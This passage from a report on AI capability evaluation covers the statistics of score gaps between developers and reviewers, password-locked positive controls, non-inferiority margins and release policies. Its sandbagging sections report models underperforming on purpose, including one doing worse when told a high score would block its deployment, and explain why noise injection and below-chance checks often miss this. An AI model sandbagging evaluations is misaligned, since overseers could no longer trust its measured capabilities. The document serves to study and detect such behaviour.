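The reviewer then applies the procedure to the real model and gets 30%, the same as the developer. With 100 tasks and five runs each, chance can hide a rise of up to about 4 points. If the procedure recovers at least 72% of any hidden gap, a gap of more than 5.6 points (4 / 0.72) would probably have shown up. The reviewer can therefore report that the model's ceiling on these tasks is probably no higher than about 36%, rather than only that no higher score was found. The 4-point and 72% limits both hold at least 92% of the time, provided that the real model responds to elicitation as the controls did.

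The same 30% would mean much less if the controls had gone differently:

| Average recovery on five controls | Standard deviation | Lower limit for the next model | Largest hidden gap not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.6 points | 72% | 5.6 points |
| 85% | 20 points | 38% | 10.5 points |
| 30% | 5.6 points | 17% | 23.7 points |

Without a control, the reviewer can't rule out a hidden gap of any size. More runs on the real model would reduce the 4 points that chance can hide, but only a better procedure or more controls would address low or erratic recovery.

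Some reviewers may record only whether the procedure unlocked each model. If it unlocked ten out of ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such models, by the calculation used earlier for ten failed attacks. Larger panels are feasible. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used 48 locked models, and unlocking all 48 would lower the limit to 6% if the models were independent. But all 48 came from three base models, so they resemble a cluster of related tasks and the true limit would be higher. The best control would probably be a locked copy of the model under review, which usually only the developer could make.

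### Sandbagging and ordinary under-elicitation

A low score may also be deliberate. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance in an evaluation, initiated by either the developer or the model. In one of the paper's tests, Mistral Large was told to do its best on mathematics questions. It did worse when a note in the test files implied that a high score would prevent its deployment than when the note implied the opposite.

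Repeating a test doesn't reveal sandbagging or ordinary under-elicitation, because both lower the model's chance of success on each task, and more runs only measure that lowered chance more precisely. A sandbagging model's scores may vary no more between runs than an honest model's.

Taylor and colleagues describe an AISI exercise in which one team prepared five models and a second team had to find the two that were password-locked, without knowing how the first team had made them. The other three were benign, but the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the second team.

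In the first phase, the investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They strongly suspected all three benign models, including a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. They also said they were confident that only one of the five should be deployed, and it was one of the two locked models.

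In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could use fine-tuning, and they classified two of the five models correctly. They did much better at restoring performance than at classifying. Training on a single correct demonstration raised one locked model above its score with the password on every task they tried. They ran out of time to do this with the other locked model on the hacking tasks where it underperformed, but a later test showed that it would have worked.

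However, benign models also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the small reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

The size of a score increase could also mislead. The password raised the second locked model's score on the hacking tasks by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35, so fine-tuning must have done more than undo the lock. The investigators also kept the stage of training with the highest score, which tends to overstate the gain.

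If fine-tuning raises a model's score, that is good evidence that the model can reach the higher score with a little training. A reviewer can use this to challenge a safety claim that covers attackers who can fine-tune the model, but it is poor evidence that the model was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* recommends on-task fine-tuning for removing sandbagging, but still considers detection important because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. It also notes that outside testers don't always have the access they need to fine-tune.

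### Adding noise to a model's weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. They added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and measured its score again. Noise should damage an ordinary model, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. They divided the highest score with noise by the score without it. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models they had locked or told to underperform.

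Each ratio came from the best of about 500 noisy versions, made with 100 noise levels and five random draws, so chance alone will usually raise the ratio above 1 even for a model that isn't sandbagging. Tice and colleagues allowed for this by comparing sandbagging models with ordinary ones treated the same way. A reviewer who has only one model and doesn't know whether it is sandbagging can't make that comparison.

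The difference was much smaller in AISI's exercise. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it was not, with standard deviations larger than the difference. They concluded that weight noise does not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. A rise under noise may show that a model can do better, but not why it did worse. The absence of a rise doesn't rule out hidden capability either, since noise recovered only 0% to 3% of the gap in the eleven locked models that Le and colleagues tested.

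A score well below chance on a multiple-choice test is another possible sign of hidden capability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this check from clinical psychology, where a patient who scores that low must know some of the answers to avoid them. On the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, guessing gives 25% on average, and a score below about 19% would be hard to explain by chance. But when the small models in that study were told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that imitates a weaker one would also go undetected, because weaker models usually score at or above chance.

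### How closely locked models resemble natural failures

A capability that researchers lock on purpose is probably easier to unlock than one that is hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks after the models' main training, and such late changes can be superficial. To test this, they trained very small models on a toy task with the lock present from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the number was still small.

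A second difference is that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their locked models specifically to do the task well when given the password, so good answers were easy to elicit. An ability that a model picked up incidentally and has never been trained to use may take far more demonstrations to elicit. For this reason, they consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about sandbagging.

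Even for sandbagging, the resemblance is uncertain. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that decides for itself to underperform may have to reason about when and how to do so, which could make it easier to catch. It might also adapt to the reviewer's methods, which would make its hidden capability harder to elicit. Le and colleagues did not test naturally occurring sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still uses locked models as a standard test case.

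A password also unlocks only capability that a prompt can elicit. The test doesn't measure what a model would gain from better tools, a scaffold with more memory or a larger token budget, which caused some of the largest gaps in the earlier cases. A reviewer could unlock every model in the panel and still stop the real model's runs too early. The reviewer could add a control for which the gain from better elicitation is already known, such as GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF. It solved 26 of 85 tasks with the original agent and 71 with better prompting and tools. If an elicitation team started from the original agent, without having seen the published improvements, and reached only 40 tasks, it would have closed less than a third of that gap.

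## What the cases share, and an order of checks

The seven cases differ in how large the gap was and in how well anyone could explain it:

| Case | Gap | Could chance explain it? | Is the cause known? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, two checkpoints | 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 | Yes | No | p = 0.37 |
| GPQA Diamond, different prompts and temperatures | 74% to 80% | Yes, if each score is one run | No | Unchanged repeats varied as much |
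| Terminal-Bench 2.0, memory limits | 6 points | No | Yes | One tester changed only the limit |
| InterCode-CTF | 29% against 95% | No | In part | GPT-4o rose from 26 to 71 of 85 tasks with new prompting and tools |
| o3 on FrontierMath | about 10% against over 25% | No | No | Model and set-up both changed |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 35.9 points at maximum effort | No | Yes, the harness as a whole | One tester changed only the harness |
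| Password-locked models | Set by the researchers | No | Yes | The password restores the score |

More runs would help with the first two rows, because a gap due to chance shrinks as runs accumulate, but not with FrontierMath or Terminal-Bench, where a tight memory limit blocks the same solutions every time. In the last two rows, the gap appears only when somebody changes the set-up. If a developer and a reviewer had both tested Astra in the Standard harness, they would have agreed on a score about 36 points below what the model could reach.

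The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether its cause is known. The 15-point gap on FrontierMath is unexplained, although the 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench has a known cause. In every case with a clear cause, one team ran both sides of the comparison and changed only one thing.

Large unexplained gaps are probably rare on simple tests. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA runs with the scores developers reported for frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, and most agreed closely. Agentic tests have many more settings that two parties can choose differently.

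### Two values of z for one gap

Suppose a developer and a reviewer test the same model on the same 40 hacking tasks, each running every task five times. The developer gets 30% and the reviewer gets 40%. The within-task variance, p(1 − p), averages 0.10 across tasks.

A reviewer who treats the scores as two independent samples of 40 tasks would calculate

SE = √( 0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 40 ) = 0.106

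z = 0.10 / 0.106 = 0.9

Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time, so the reviewer would probably dismiss it. This calculation ignores the benefit of running each task five times, but allowing for that raises z only to 1.2. The larger problem is that it includes task-sampling variance, which the two sides share. The same-model, same-tasks formula leaves it out:

SE = √( 2 × 0.10 / (40 × 5) ) = 0.032

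z = 0.10 / 0.032 = 3.2

The p-value is now about 0.002, and the 95% interval for the gap is 10 ± 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The value of 0.10 comes from variation between runs of the same task. If the reviewer had only the two average scores, Wang's approximation would give 0.114 and a z of 3.0. Some tests vary less. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran one web-programming configuration twice at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. Half of that share, 0.06, estimates the mean of p(1 − p).

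### Shuffling the runs within each task

The z-score relies on a bell curve, which is only an approximation with 40 tasks. A within-task permutation test avoids that approximation. The tester takes the ten results for one task, five from each set-up, and randomly splits them into two new groups of five. If the two set-ups are equivalent, all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs are equally likely. The tester does this for all 40 tasks, calculates the gap between the two shuffled overall scores, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 10 points in either direction.

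Here are two sets of results that fit the example. The developer's results are the same in both:

| Number of tasks | Developer's successes, of 5 | Reviewer's successes, gap spread out | Reviewer's successes, gap concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Real results would be less tidy, since the developer would do better on some tasks by chance. In both versions the reviewer has 80 successes in 200 runs, the developer has 60, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.10. The permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the spread-out version and 0.005 for the concentrated one.

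The tester can't do this with the two average scores alone, because they don't show how the successes were spread over the tasks. If all 40 tasks were equally hard, for example, z for the ten-point gap would be only 2.1. The shuffle requires only the number of successes on each task if scoring is pass-or-fail, but the score of every run if tasks give partial credit. With either kind of scoring, the reviewer should ask for one row per run, with its start time, because averages also hide faulty runs.

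Published comparisons often lack these details. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Only the averages were public, so the analysis had to treat the models' results as independent samples, although all the models had answered the same questions.

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) applies the within-task test to real data. It compares two ways of showing an agent how to do a task, with three runs of each on 43 tasks. Shuffling the 129 results per method within tasks gave a p-value of 0.034. A simpler test, which counted a task as passed if at least two of its three runs succeeded, gave almost the same p-value (0.031). Six tasks had different outcomes under the two methods, and all six favored the same method.

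A small p-value from the within-task test shows that the set-ups differ on these 40 tasks. To test whether the reviewer's advantage would carry over to new tasks, the tester can treat each task's difference as a single observation and flip its sign at random. In the concentrated version only four tasks differ, so there are 16 possible sign patterns. Two of them are as extreme as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The reviewer would have found a real difference on four tasks but little evidence about any others.

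When tasks come in related groups, the signs within a group should flip together. *FDE-Bench* (2026) does this with 14 families of tasks, which allow 16,384 patterns of sign flips. Only 24 of these produced a difference at least as extreme as the one observed between two Gemini models, which gives a p-value of 0.0015.

### Runs that share a bad day

These tests can mislead when a server fault spoils many runs at once. Suppose four of the developer's passes through the 40 tasks scored 37.5%, and the fifth scored 0% because the server failed. The average is still 30%. Without the bad pass, the gap is 2.5 points and z is about 0.7.

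Milder shifts also make the gap less certain. Suppose conditions typically move the whole score up or down by 5 points from day to day. If each side spread its five passes over five days, the standard error of the gap would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 points, and z would fall to 2.2. If each side made all its passes on one day, the daily shifts would not average out, so the standard error would be 7.7 points and z would be 1.3. More runs on the same two days would barely reduce that standard error.

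The tester can look for such shifts by comparing the averages of whole passes. If runs are independent, the average of a single pass in the example should have a standard deviation of √(0.10/40), or 5 points. A much larger spread between passes suggests that something affected many runs at once. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), one model's average over the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 in three passes. If each case scores between 0 and 1, the average of 200 independent runs cannot have a standard deviation above 3.5 points, so something must have affected many runs together to produce that 39-point range.

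The paper therefore adds a more cautious test that counts each pass as one observation. With five passes per side and a spread of 5 points between passes, this test would give a p-value of about 0.013 in the example, compared with 0.002 when every run counts separately. A tester could also shuffle whole passes between the two sides. Neither method helps if all the developer's passes ran on a day when conditions lowered scores and all the reviewer's ran on a day when conditions raised them.

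On ordinary days, the time of testing seems to matter little. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) repeatedly sent a model the same 100 ranking requests. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that a linear effect of the hour explained less than 0.01% of the variation within questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found no sign that runs of the same problem influenced one another, but its checks could not detect slow drift or a provider returning the same stored answer every time.

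The main danger is therefore an occasional fault. *TypedBench* (2026) guards against this by running the same 200 items at the start of every session on a hosted model and comparing the result with the last accepted one. If the result has drifted, the study never merges data from before and after the drift. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, instead mixes the configurations in a single queue so that they run under the same load and at the same time of day.

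### Eight checks in order

The first three checks use data that the two parties should already have, and the next two mostly require reading. The last three need new runs, so it makes sense to leave them until the cheaper ones have failed to explain the gap. The figures in this table are for the 40-task example:

| Check | Result that favours chance | Result that favours weak elicitation by the developer |
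|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the model version, tasks, scoring rule and k | Less than about 6 points remain | The gap remains |
| 2. Deal with faulty runs | Less than about 6 points remain | The gap remains |
| 3. Run the paired test | A large p-value | A small p-value, with the reviewer ahead |
| 4. Find the tasks behind the gap | Both sides have mixed results on them | The developer always fails and the reviewer always succeeds |
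| 5. Read the transcripts | Both sides fail in similar ways | The developer's runs share a fixable failure |
| 6. Repeat both set-ups | A new gap near zero | A new gap near 10 points |
| 7. Change one setting at a time | No change has a clear effect | One change explains most of the gap |
| 8. Raise the token budget | The developer's score stays level | The developer's score rises towards the reviewer's |

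A result in the last column is convincing only after the earlier checks have ruled out other causes. For example, a small p-value is as consistent with a newer checkpoint as with a better scaffold.

### Checks on existing results

**Matching the measurements.** Comparing scores that use different values of k can create a large gap. In the spread-out version of the example, the reviewer solved 24 of the 40 tasks (60%) at least once. That is 30 points above the developer's single-attempt score of 30%, but 20 of those points come from the difference in k. If the two parties used different graders, each can grade the other's saved transcripts, which takes little work and no new runs.

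Rules for excluding runs belong here as well. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, reports that any run that hit the limit on steps or output tokens was excluded and repeated. This affected 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered the model's score by about 3 points, assuming each fell on a different task of average difficulty.

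**Dealing with faulty runs.** Both sides should use the same definition of a fault and settle it before they see how it affects the gap. If a developer's score drops significantly after runs are removed or repeated, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. A careful developer can prevent many machine faults. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing limits for version 4.0 of its tasks, which reduced timeouts and errors. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the output limit, which are harder to classify as faults.

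**Finding the tasks behind the gap.** Run-to-run variance is concentrated in a few tasks, so a gap that comes from only a few tasks need not have a specific cause. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), ten model deployments each attempted 28 physics-software tasks five times, and 231 of the 280 deployment-task pairs gave the same outcome every time. Nguyen ran an unchanged agent eight times on 128 programming tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so the other 35 accounted for all the variation between runs. The average moved by only 1.17 points when the whole test was repeated.

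The pattern within those few tasks is more informative. A task solved in two of the developer's five runs and three of the reviewer's is weak evidence of anything. Five failures against five successes are much harder to explain by chance. Such a split is most likely on a task that the model solves half the time, and even there its probability, counting both directions, is 1 in 512. Across 40 tasks, chance would produce at most 0.08 such splits on average, and the concentrated version has four.

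### Sorting the failures

The reviewer can start with the transcripts from those four tasks. METR advises testers to separate spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works for almost any task. For example, the software may have cut off the instructions, or the agent may have submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Refusals also count as spurious, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea or losing track of information from earlier in the run, have no obvious fix.

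Some failures are harder to classify because fixing them for one task could hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to more mistakes. METR calls these failures trade-offs and lets the tester either fix them during the test or work on them beforehand with separate development tasks.

METR suggests two signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, and the model makes the same mistake repeatedly in the same direction. For spurious failures, the tester should fix the problem and repeat the run, continue the run from that point, or count it as a success. The tester should try to reduce real failures on the development tasks but leave any that appear in the final test. METR based these categories on experience and had not tested whether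 failures divide this way.

In the concentrated version, the reviewer would read the developer's 20 failed runs on the four tasks. If 18 of them ended with the agent waiting for confirmation when no user was present, the developer under-elicited the model. If the developer's container lacked a program that the task requires, the runs were faulty. The reviewer's 20 successes need to be read too, because an answer file left on the reviewer's machine would produce the same pattern.

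In the spread-out version, the reviewer has no obvious place to start, because the developer has 140 failures and the reviewer has 120. The reviewer can draw a random sample of failures from both sides and have someone sort them as spurious or real without knowing which side they came from. If spurious failures are equally common on both sides, they can't explain the gap, although both scores may be too low. If the failures on both sides are real, the gap is consistent with chance, but a better scaffold might still prevent some of the failures.

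### Checks that need new runs

**Repeating both set-ups.** The reviewer runs the developer's set-up again, alternating it with their own. The expected new gap is zero if the original gap was due to chance, and 10 points if the set-ups really differ by that much. With five runs per task with each set-up, the standard error is again 3.2 points, so a new gap of 5 points would be ambiguous. Ten runs per task would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

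The level of the new scores can also point to a problem that the gap between them doesn't show. If both set-ups now score 40%, the developer's original runs probably contained a fault or used a weaker version of the model. If both score 35%, chance is the more likely explanation.

**Changing one setting at a time.** Suppose the developer's and reviewer's set-ups differ in scaffold, prompt, temperature, token budget, tools and memory limit. The reviewer starts with the developer's set-up and swaps in their own settings one at a time. Starting from the reviewer's set-up and swapping in the developer's settings is also useful, because some changes help only in combination. For example, a larger token budget may be useless unless the scaffold gives the model a record of its earlier steps.

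Six tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm if none of the settings matters and the tests are independent. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. The first passes because 0.004 is below 0.0083, but the tester stops at the second because 0.012 is above 0.010. Only one setting has a demonstrated effect, although four had p-values below 0.05.

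The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, rather than the chance of having any. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/6, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/6 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Here it would accept two settings. The method seems suitable for choosing which settings to investigate further, while Holm's method is better for a public claim that a particular setting was too weak.

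The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. In the reanalysis of nine models on MMLU, Chandrahas was mainly interested in the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps were then no longer significant. A tester can also begin with a single test of whether any setting matters. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared three ways of giving an agent background information. It shuffled all three labels within each task and found no evidence of an effect for either of two agents (p = 1.00 and 0.66).

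A promising change still needs testing on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Nguyen found three changes to an agent that seemed to raise its score by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed a test with rules fixed in advance. AI agents ran these experiments and wrote the paper, but the results of individual runs are public, so others can check the calculations.

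**Raising the token budget.** The reviewer should raise the token budget in both set-ups. If the developer's score rises from 30% to 38% and the reviewer's stays at 40%, the developer's low budget explains most of the gap. If both scores rise by 8 points, the budget doesn't explain the gap, but both parties had under-elicited the model. If a score doesn't change, the budget is ruled out as the cause, but other causes are still possible.

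### Prompts and graders

A confidence interval usually covers the tasks, the runs or both. It treats the prompt and the grader as fixed, although another competent tester might have chosen different ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much these choices add. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

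variance = task variance / N + prompt variance / V + grader variance / M + run-to-run variance / (number of runs)

where N is the number of tasks, V the number of prompts and M the number of graders. Messing's full version also includes interactions, such as a grader that is strict about only some tasks. Adding tasks reduces the first term but leaves the second and third unchanged. With one prompt and one grader, a large test can therefore have a narrow interval around a misleading score. In Messing's simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons.

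On AILuminate, a safety test in which AI models judge whether answers are acceptable, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. In the two applications that Messing highlights, safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. These proportions would not apply to hacking tasks with an exact flag to find, but the variance from judges could also be large in tests where an AI model grades an essay or a laboratory protocol.

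Differences between prompts can also come from an ordinary fault in one of them. Four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU. A fifth omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded the fifth version. Counting its unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

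For agents, Messing treats each harness as a different prompt. Terminal-Bench 2.0's published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The effect of a harness varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

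If that figure also applied to the 40-task example, and each party had picked one harness, the standard error of the gap would rise from 3.2 to at least 5.9 points and z would fall to 1.7 or less. Two competent testers might therefore get a ten-point gap without either choosing an unusually poor harness. This is relevant to whether the developer was careless, but it doesn't make the developer's 30% a safe estimate, because an attacker can use the reviewer's harness too.

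Vrdoljak and colleagues report several kinds of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 67.3%, the 95% interval is ±4.7 points when it reflects the choice of tasks and ±1.9 when it reflects only repeated runs. They compare models with paired tests, corrected for multiple comparisons by Holm's method. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +9.7 and a p-value of 0.20, so the test doesn't establish which is better. A reviewer who repeats the evaluation on the same model and tasks would start with the ±1.9 and multiply it by √2, because the new score also varies from run to run.

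But those run-to-run intervals come from only five pass averages per model and can be far off. Claude Fable 5.1 has the narrowest interval, ±0.4 points, even though its scores varied most between runs of the same task, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that this variation averages out across tasks, but 100 tasks with five independent runs each could reduce it only to about ±1.5 points, so the narrower interval is probably luck. A reviewer who relied on it could mistake 1.5 points of ordinary noise for a real difference. Wang recommends estimating the noise from the variation within each task, which uses much more of the data. The pass averages are still worth checking, because only they would show that a whole day's runs had gone wrong together.

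## What to conclude when the gap is inconclusive

A developer and a reviewer can work through all eight checks and still not know why their scores differ. Suppose each runs the same model three times on each of the same 40 hacking tasks, and the developer gets 20% and the reviewer 24%. If p(1 − p) again averages 0.10, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so z is about 1 and the p-value about 0.32. The developer might then report "no significant difference" and leave its safety claim unchanged.

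But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +12 points. The p-value means only that the data can't rule out a gap of zero, and they can't rule out a gap of 10 points either.

Small tests are the most likely to be inconclusive. If the reviewer's set-up is truly 10 points better, the ordinary test will miss the difference about 12% of the time with five runs per task on each side, and about 71% of the time with one run per task. A developer who needs only a non-significant result therefore has a reason to do as few runs as possible.

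### A margin fixed in advance

A safety claim needs a test that reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer and the reviewer first agree on a margin, the smallest gap that would undermine the claim. The starting assumption is that the true gap is at least that large, and the developer has to show that it is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, or an equivalence test when it checks the gap in both directions. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one. Only the upper limit matters here, because a reviewer who scores far below the developer has found no ability that the developer missed.

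The developer passes if the following bound is below the margin:

upper bound = observed gap + 1.645 × standard error

The factor is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because all of the 5% risk of error is on one side. If the true gap equals the margin, the developer will pass by luck 5% of the time, and less often if the gap is larger. With a margin of 5 points and an observed gap of 4, the results are:

| Standard error | Runs per task on each side | Ordinary test for any gap | Upper bound | Is the gap shown to be below 5 points? |
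|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | about 3 | p = 0.32 | 10.6 points | No (p = 0.40) |
| 1 point | 50 | p < 0.001 | 5.6 points | No (p = 0.16) |

With a standard error of 4 points, the data are too imprecise to support any conclusion. With a standard error of 1 point, the gap is almost certainly real and probably below 5 points, but the evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that it is below 5. An observed gap of 4 points would support that conclusion only with a standard error of about 0.6 points, which takes about 136 runs per task on each side.

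A developer whose elicitation is as good as the reviewer's can pass with far fewer runs. If the true gap is zero, 13 runs per task on each side give an 80% chance of passing. More runs help a careful developer in this test, whereas in the ordinary test they could only increase the chance of finding a problem.

The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results, since a developer who had already seen an upper bound of 5.6 could propose a margin of 6. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice. This means that testers agree on their objectives and methods before they collect any data.

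### Distance to the danger threshold

A gap of 4 points matters if it could carry the model across the threshold in the safety claim. To check this, a tester can calculate an upper bound for each score in the same way, adding 1.645 standard errors to it. If the claim extends to systems outside the test, the standard error must include task-sampling variance. For the 40 tasks, the bounds are:

| Score | Upper bound with 3 runs per task | Upper bound with 50 runs per task |
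|---|---|---|
| Developer's 20% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| Reviewer's 24% | 32.8% | 31.6% |

If the threshold is 50%, all four bounds are well below it, and the claim holds whichever score is right. If the threshold is 30%, the developer's score supports the claim but the reviewer's does not, so the conclusion depends on the unexplained 4-point gap. Increasing the number of runs from 3 to 50 hardly lowers the bounds, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The two parties would need more tasks to resolve it.

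The parties can also use the distance to the threshold to decide how large the margin should be. They could agree to set the margin at half the distance from the developer's upper bound to the threshold, and calculate it after the developer reports its score but before the reviewer starts. With three runs per task, the upper bound is 22 points below a threshold of 50% but only 2 points below a threshold of 30%, so the margins would be 11 points and 1 point. With the 11-point margin, the developer would pass even with three runs per task.

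These bounds describe what each set-up achieved, and the model's ceiling may be higher than both. A reviewer who has tested positive controls can add an allowance for the ability the procedure tends to miss. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends conservative thresholds for a similar reason. If the threshold is well below the level at which the model becomes dangerous, a better elicitation method found after release would not immediately create a serious risk.

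### Prior odds

Two reviewers can look at the same gap and reasonably disagree about its cause, because they started with different opinions of the developer's testing. Bayes' rule shows how the gap should change those opinions:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (likelihood of the gap under weak elicitation / likelihood of the gap under chance)

Suppose the earlier checks have left only two explanations, chance or weak elicitation that lowered the developer's score by 5 points. The observed gap is 4 points with a standard error of 4, which puts it a quarter of a standard error from the 5 points expected under weak elicitation and one standard error from the zero expected under chance. The height of a bell curve at z standard errors from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the observed gap is 0.97 / 0.61, or 1.6, times as likely under weak elicitation as under chance.

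A reviewer who initially put the chance of weak elicitation at 10% had odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises the chance to 15%. A reviewer who started at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, ends at 83%, so the gap barely changes either estimate. With a standard error of 1 point, the same gap would give a ratio of about 1,800, and even the first reviewer would end above 99%.

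The likelihood ratio depends on how much weak elicitation would have lowered the score. If weak elicitation typically lowered scores by 10 points, a gap of only 4 points would slightly favor chance, with a ratio of 0.54. Reviewers should therefore state both their prior odds and how large a drop they expect from weak elicitation.

Developers also need to give reasons for their prior probability that the model was under-elicited. A low prior is justified if their methods recovered most of the hidden ability in a set of positive controls, but not if they used one basic scaffold and a small token budget. The prior should also account for incentives. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

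Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest that attaching probabilities could make a safety case more accurate. For example, if a reviewer is 85% confident that the developer elicited the model well enough and 90% confident that the tasks represent real attacks, the probability that both claims are true is about 77%, assuming they are independent. An unexplained gap can then reduce confidence in the case without overturning it.

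### Three policies for an unexplained gap

One policy is to treat a gap as noise until somebody shows otherwise. This is the usual approach in significance testing, and Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of differences below 3 points on coding leaderboards is similar. It stops testers from spending weeks on gaps that would disappear in a repeat. It works well for ranking products, where wrongly calling two models equal does little harm. In a safety review, however, it favours the developer whenever the result is uncertain, even if the only reason for the uncertainty is that the test was small.

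Another policy is to accept the higher credible score until the developer explains the gap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments for developers, offers some support for this. Its recitals, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, endorse the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a risk to be fully assessed. They don't mention disagreements between two scores, so applying the principle here is an interpretation. The case for this policy is that the reviewer's result shows what at least one competent tester could get out of the model, and an attacker might do the same.

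If the parties dismiss a real gap, the developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Goemans and colleagues note that an openly released model can't be effectively withdrawn, because other people will already have copies. If the parties act on noise, they pay for more tests and delay the release, and legitimate users may face needless restrictions. For the reviewer who ended at 15%, delaying the release is worthwhile if a wrongful release would do more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a needless delay. For the reviewer at 83%, it is worthwhile even if a wrongful release would do only a quarter as much harm as a needless delay.

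A third policy is to report results as a function of effort rather than look for a single correct score. ARC Prize did a simple version of this by publishing results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and AISI does it by plotting progress against tokens used. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes flexible token limits in developers' cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer's 20% and the reviewer's 24% don't conflict if they lie on the same curve at different budgets.

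Measuring full curves takes many runs, and estimating them from only a few is risky. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five runs per task to predict measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. Calculating these measures directly from the observed success rates gave average errors of 13 to 15 points on three datasets. First estimating how success rates were distributed across all the tasks reduced the errors to 1.4–6.6 points. The direct calculation was sometimes more accurate for measures that needed five attempts or fewer.

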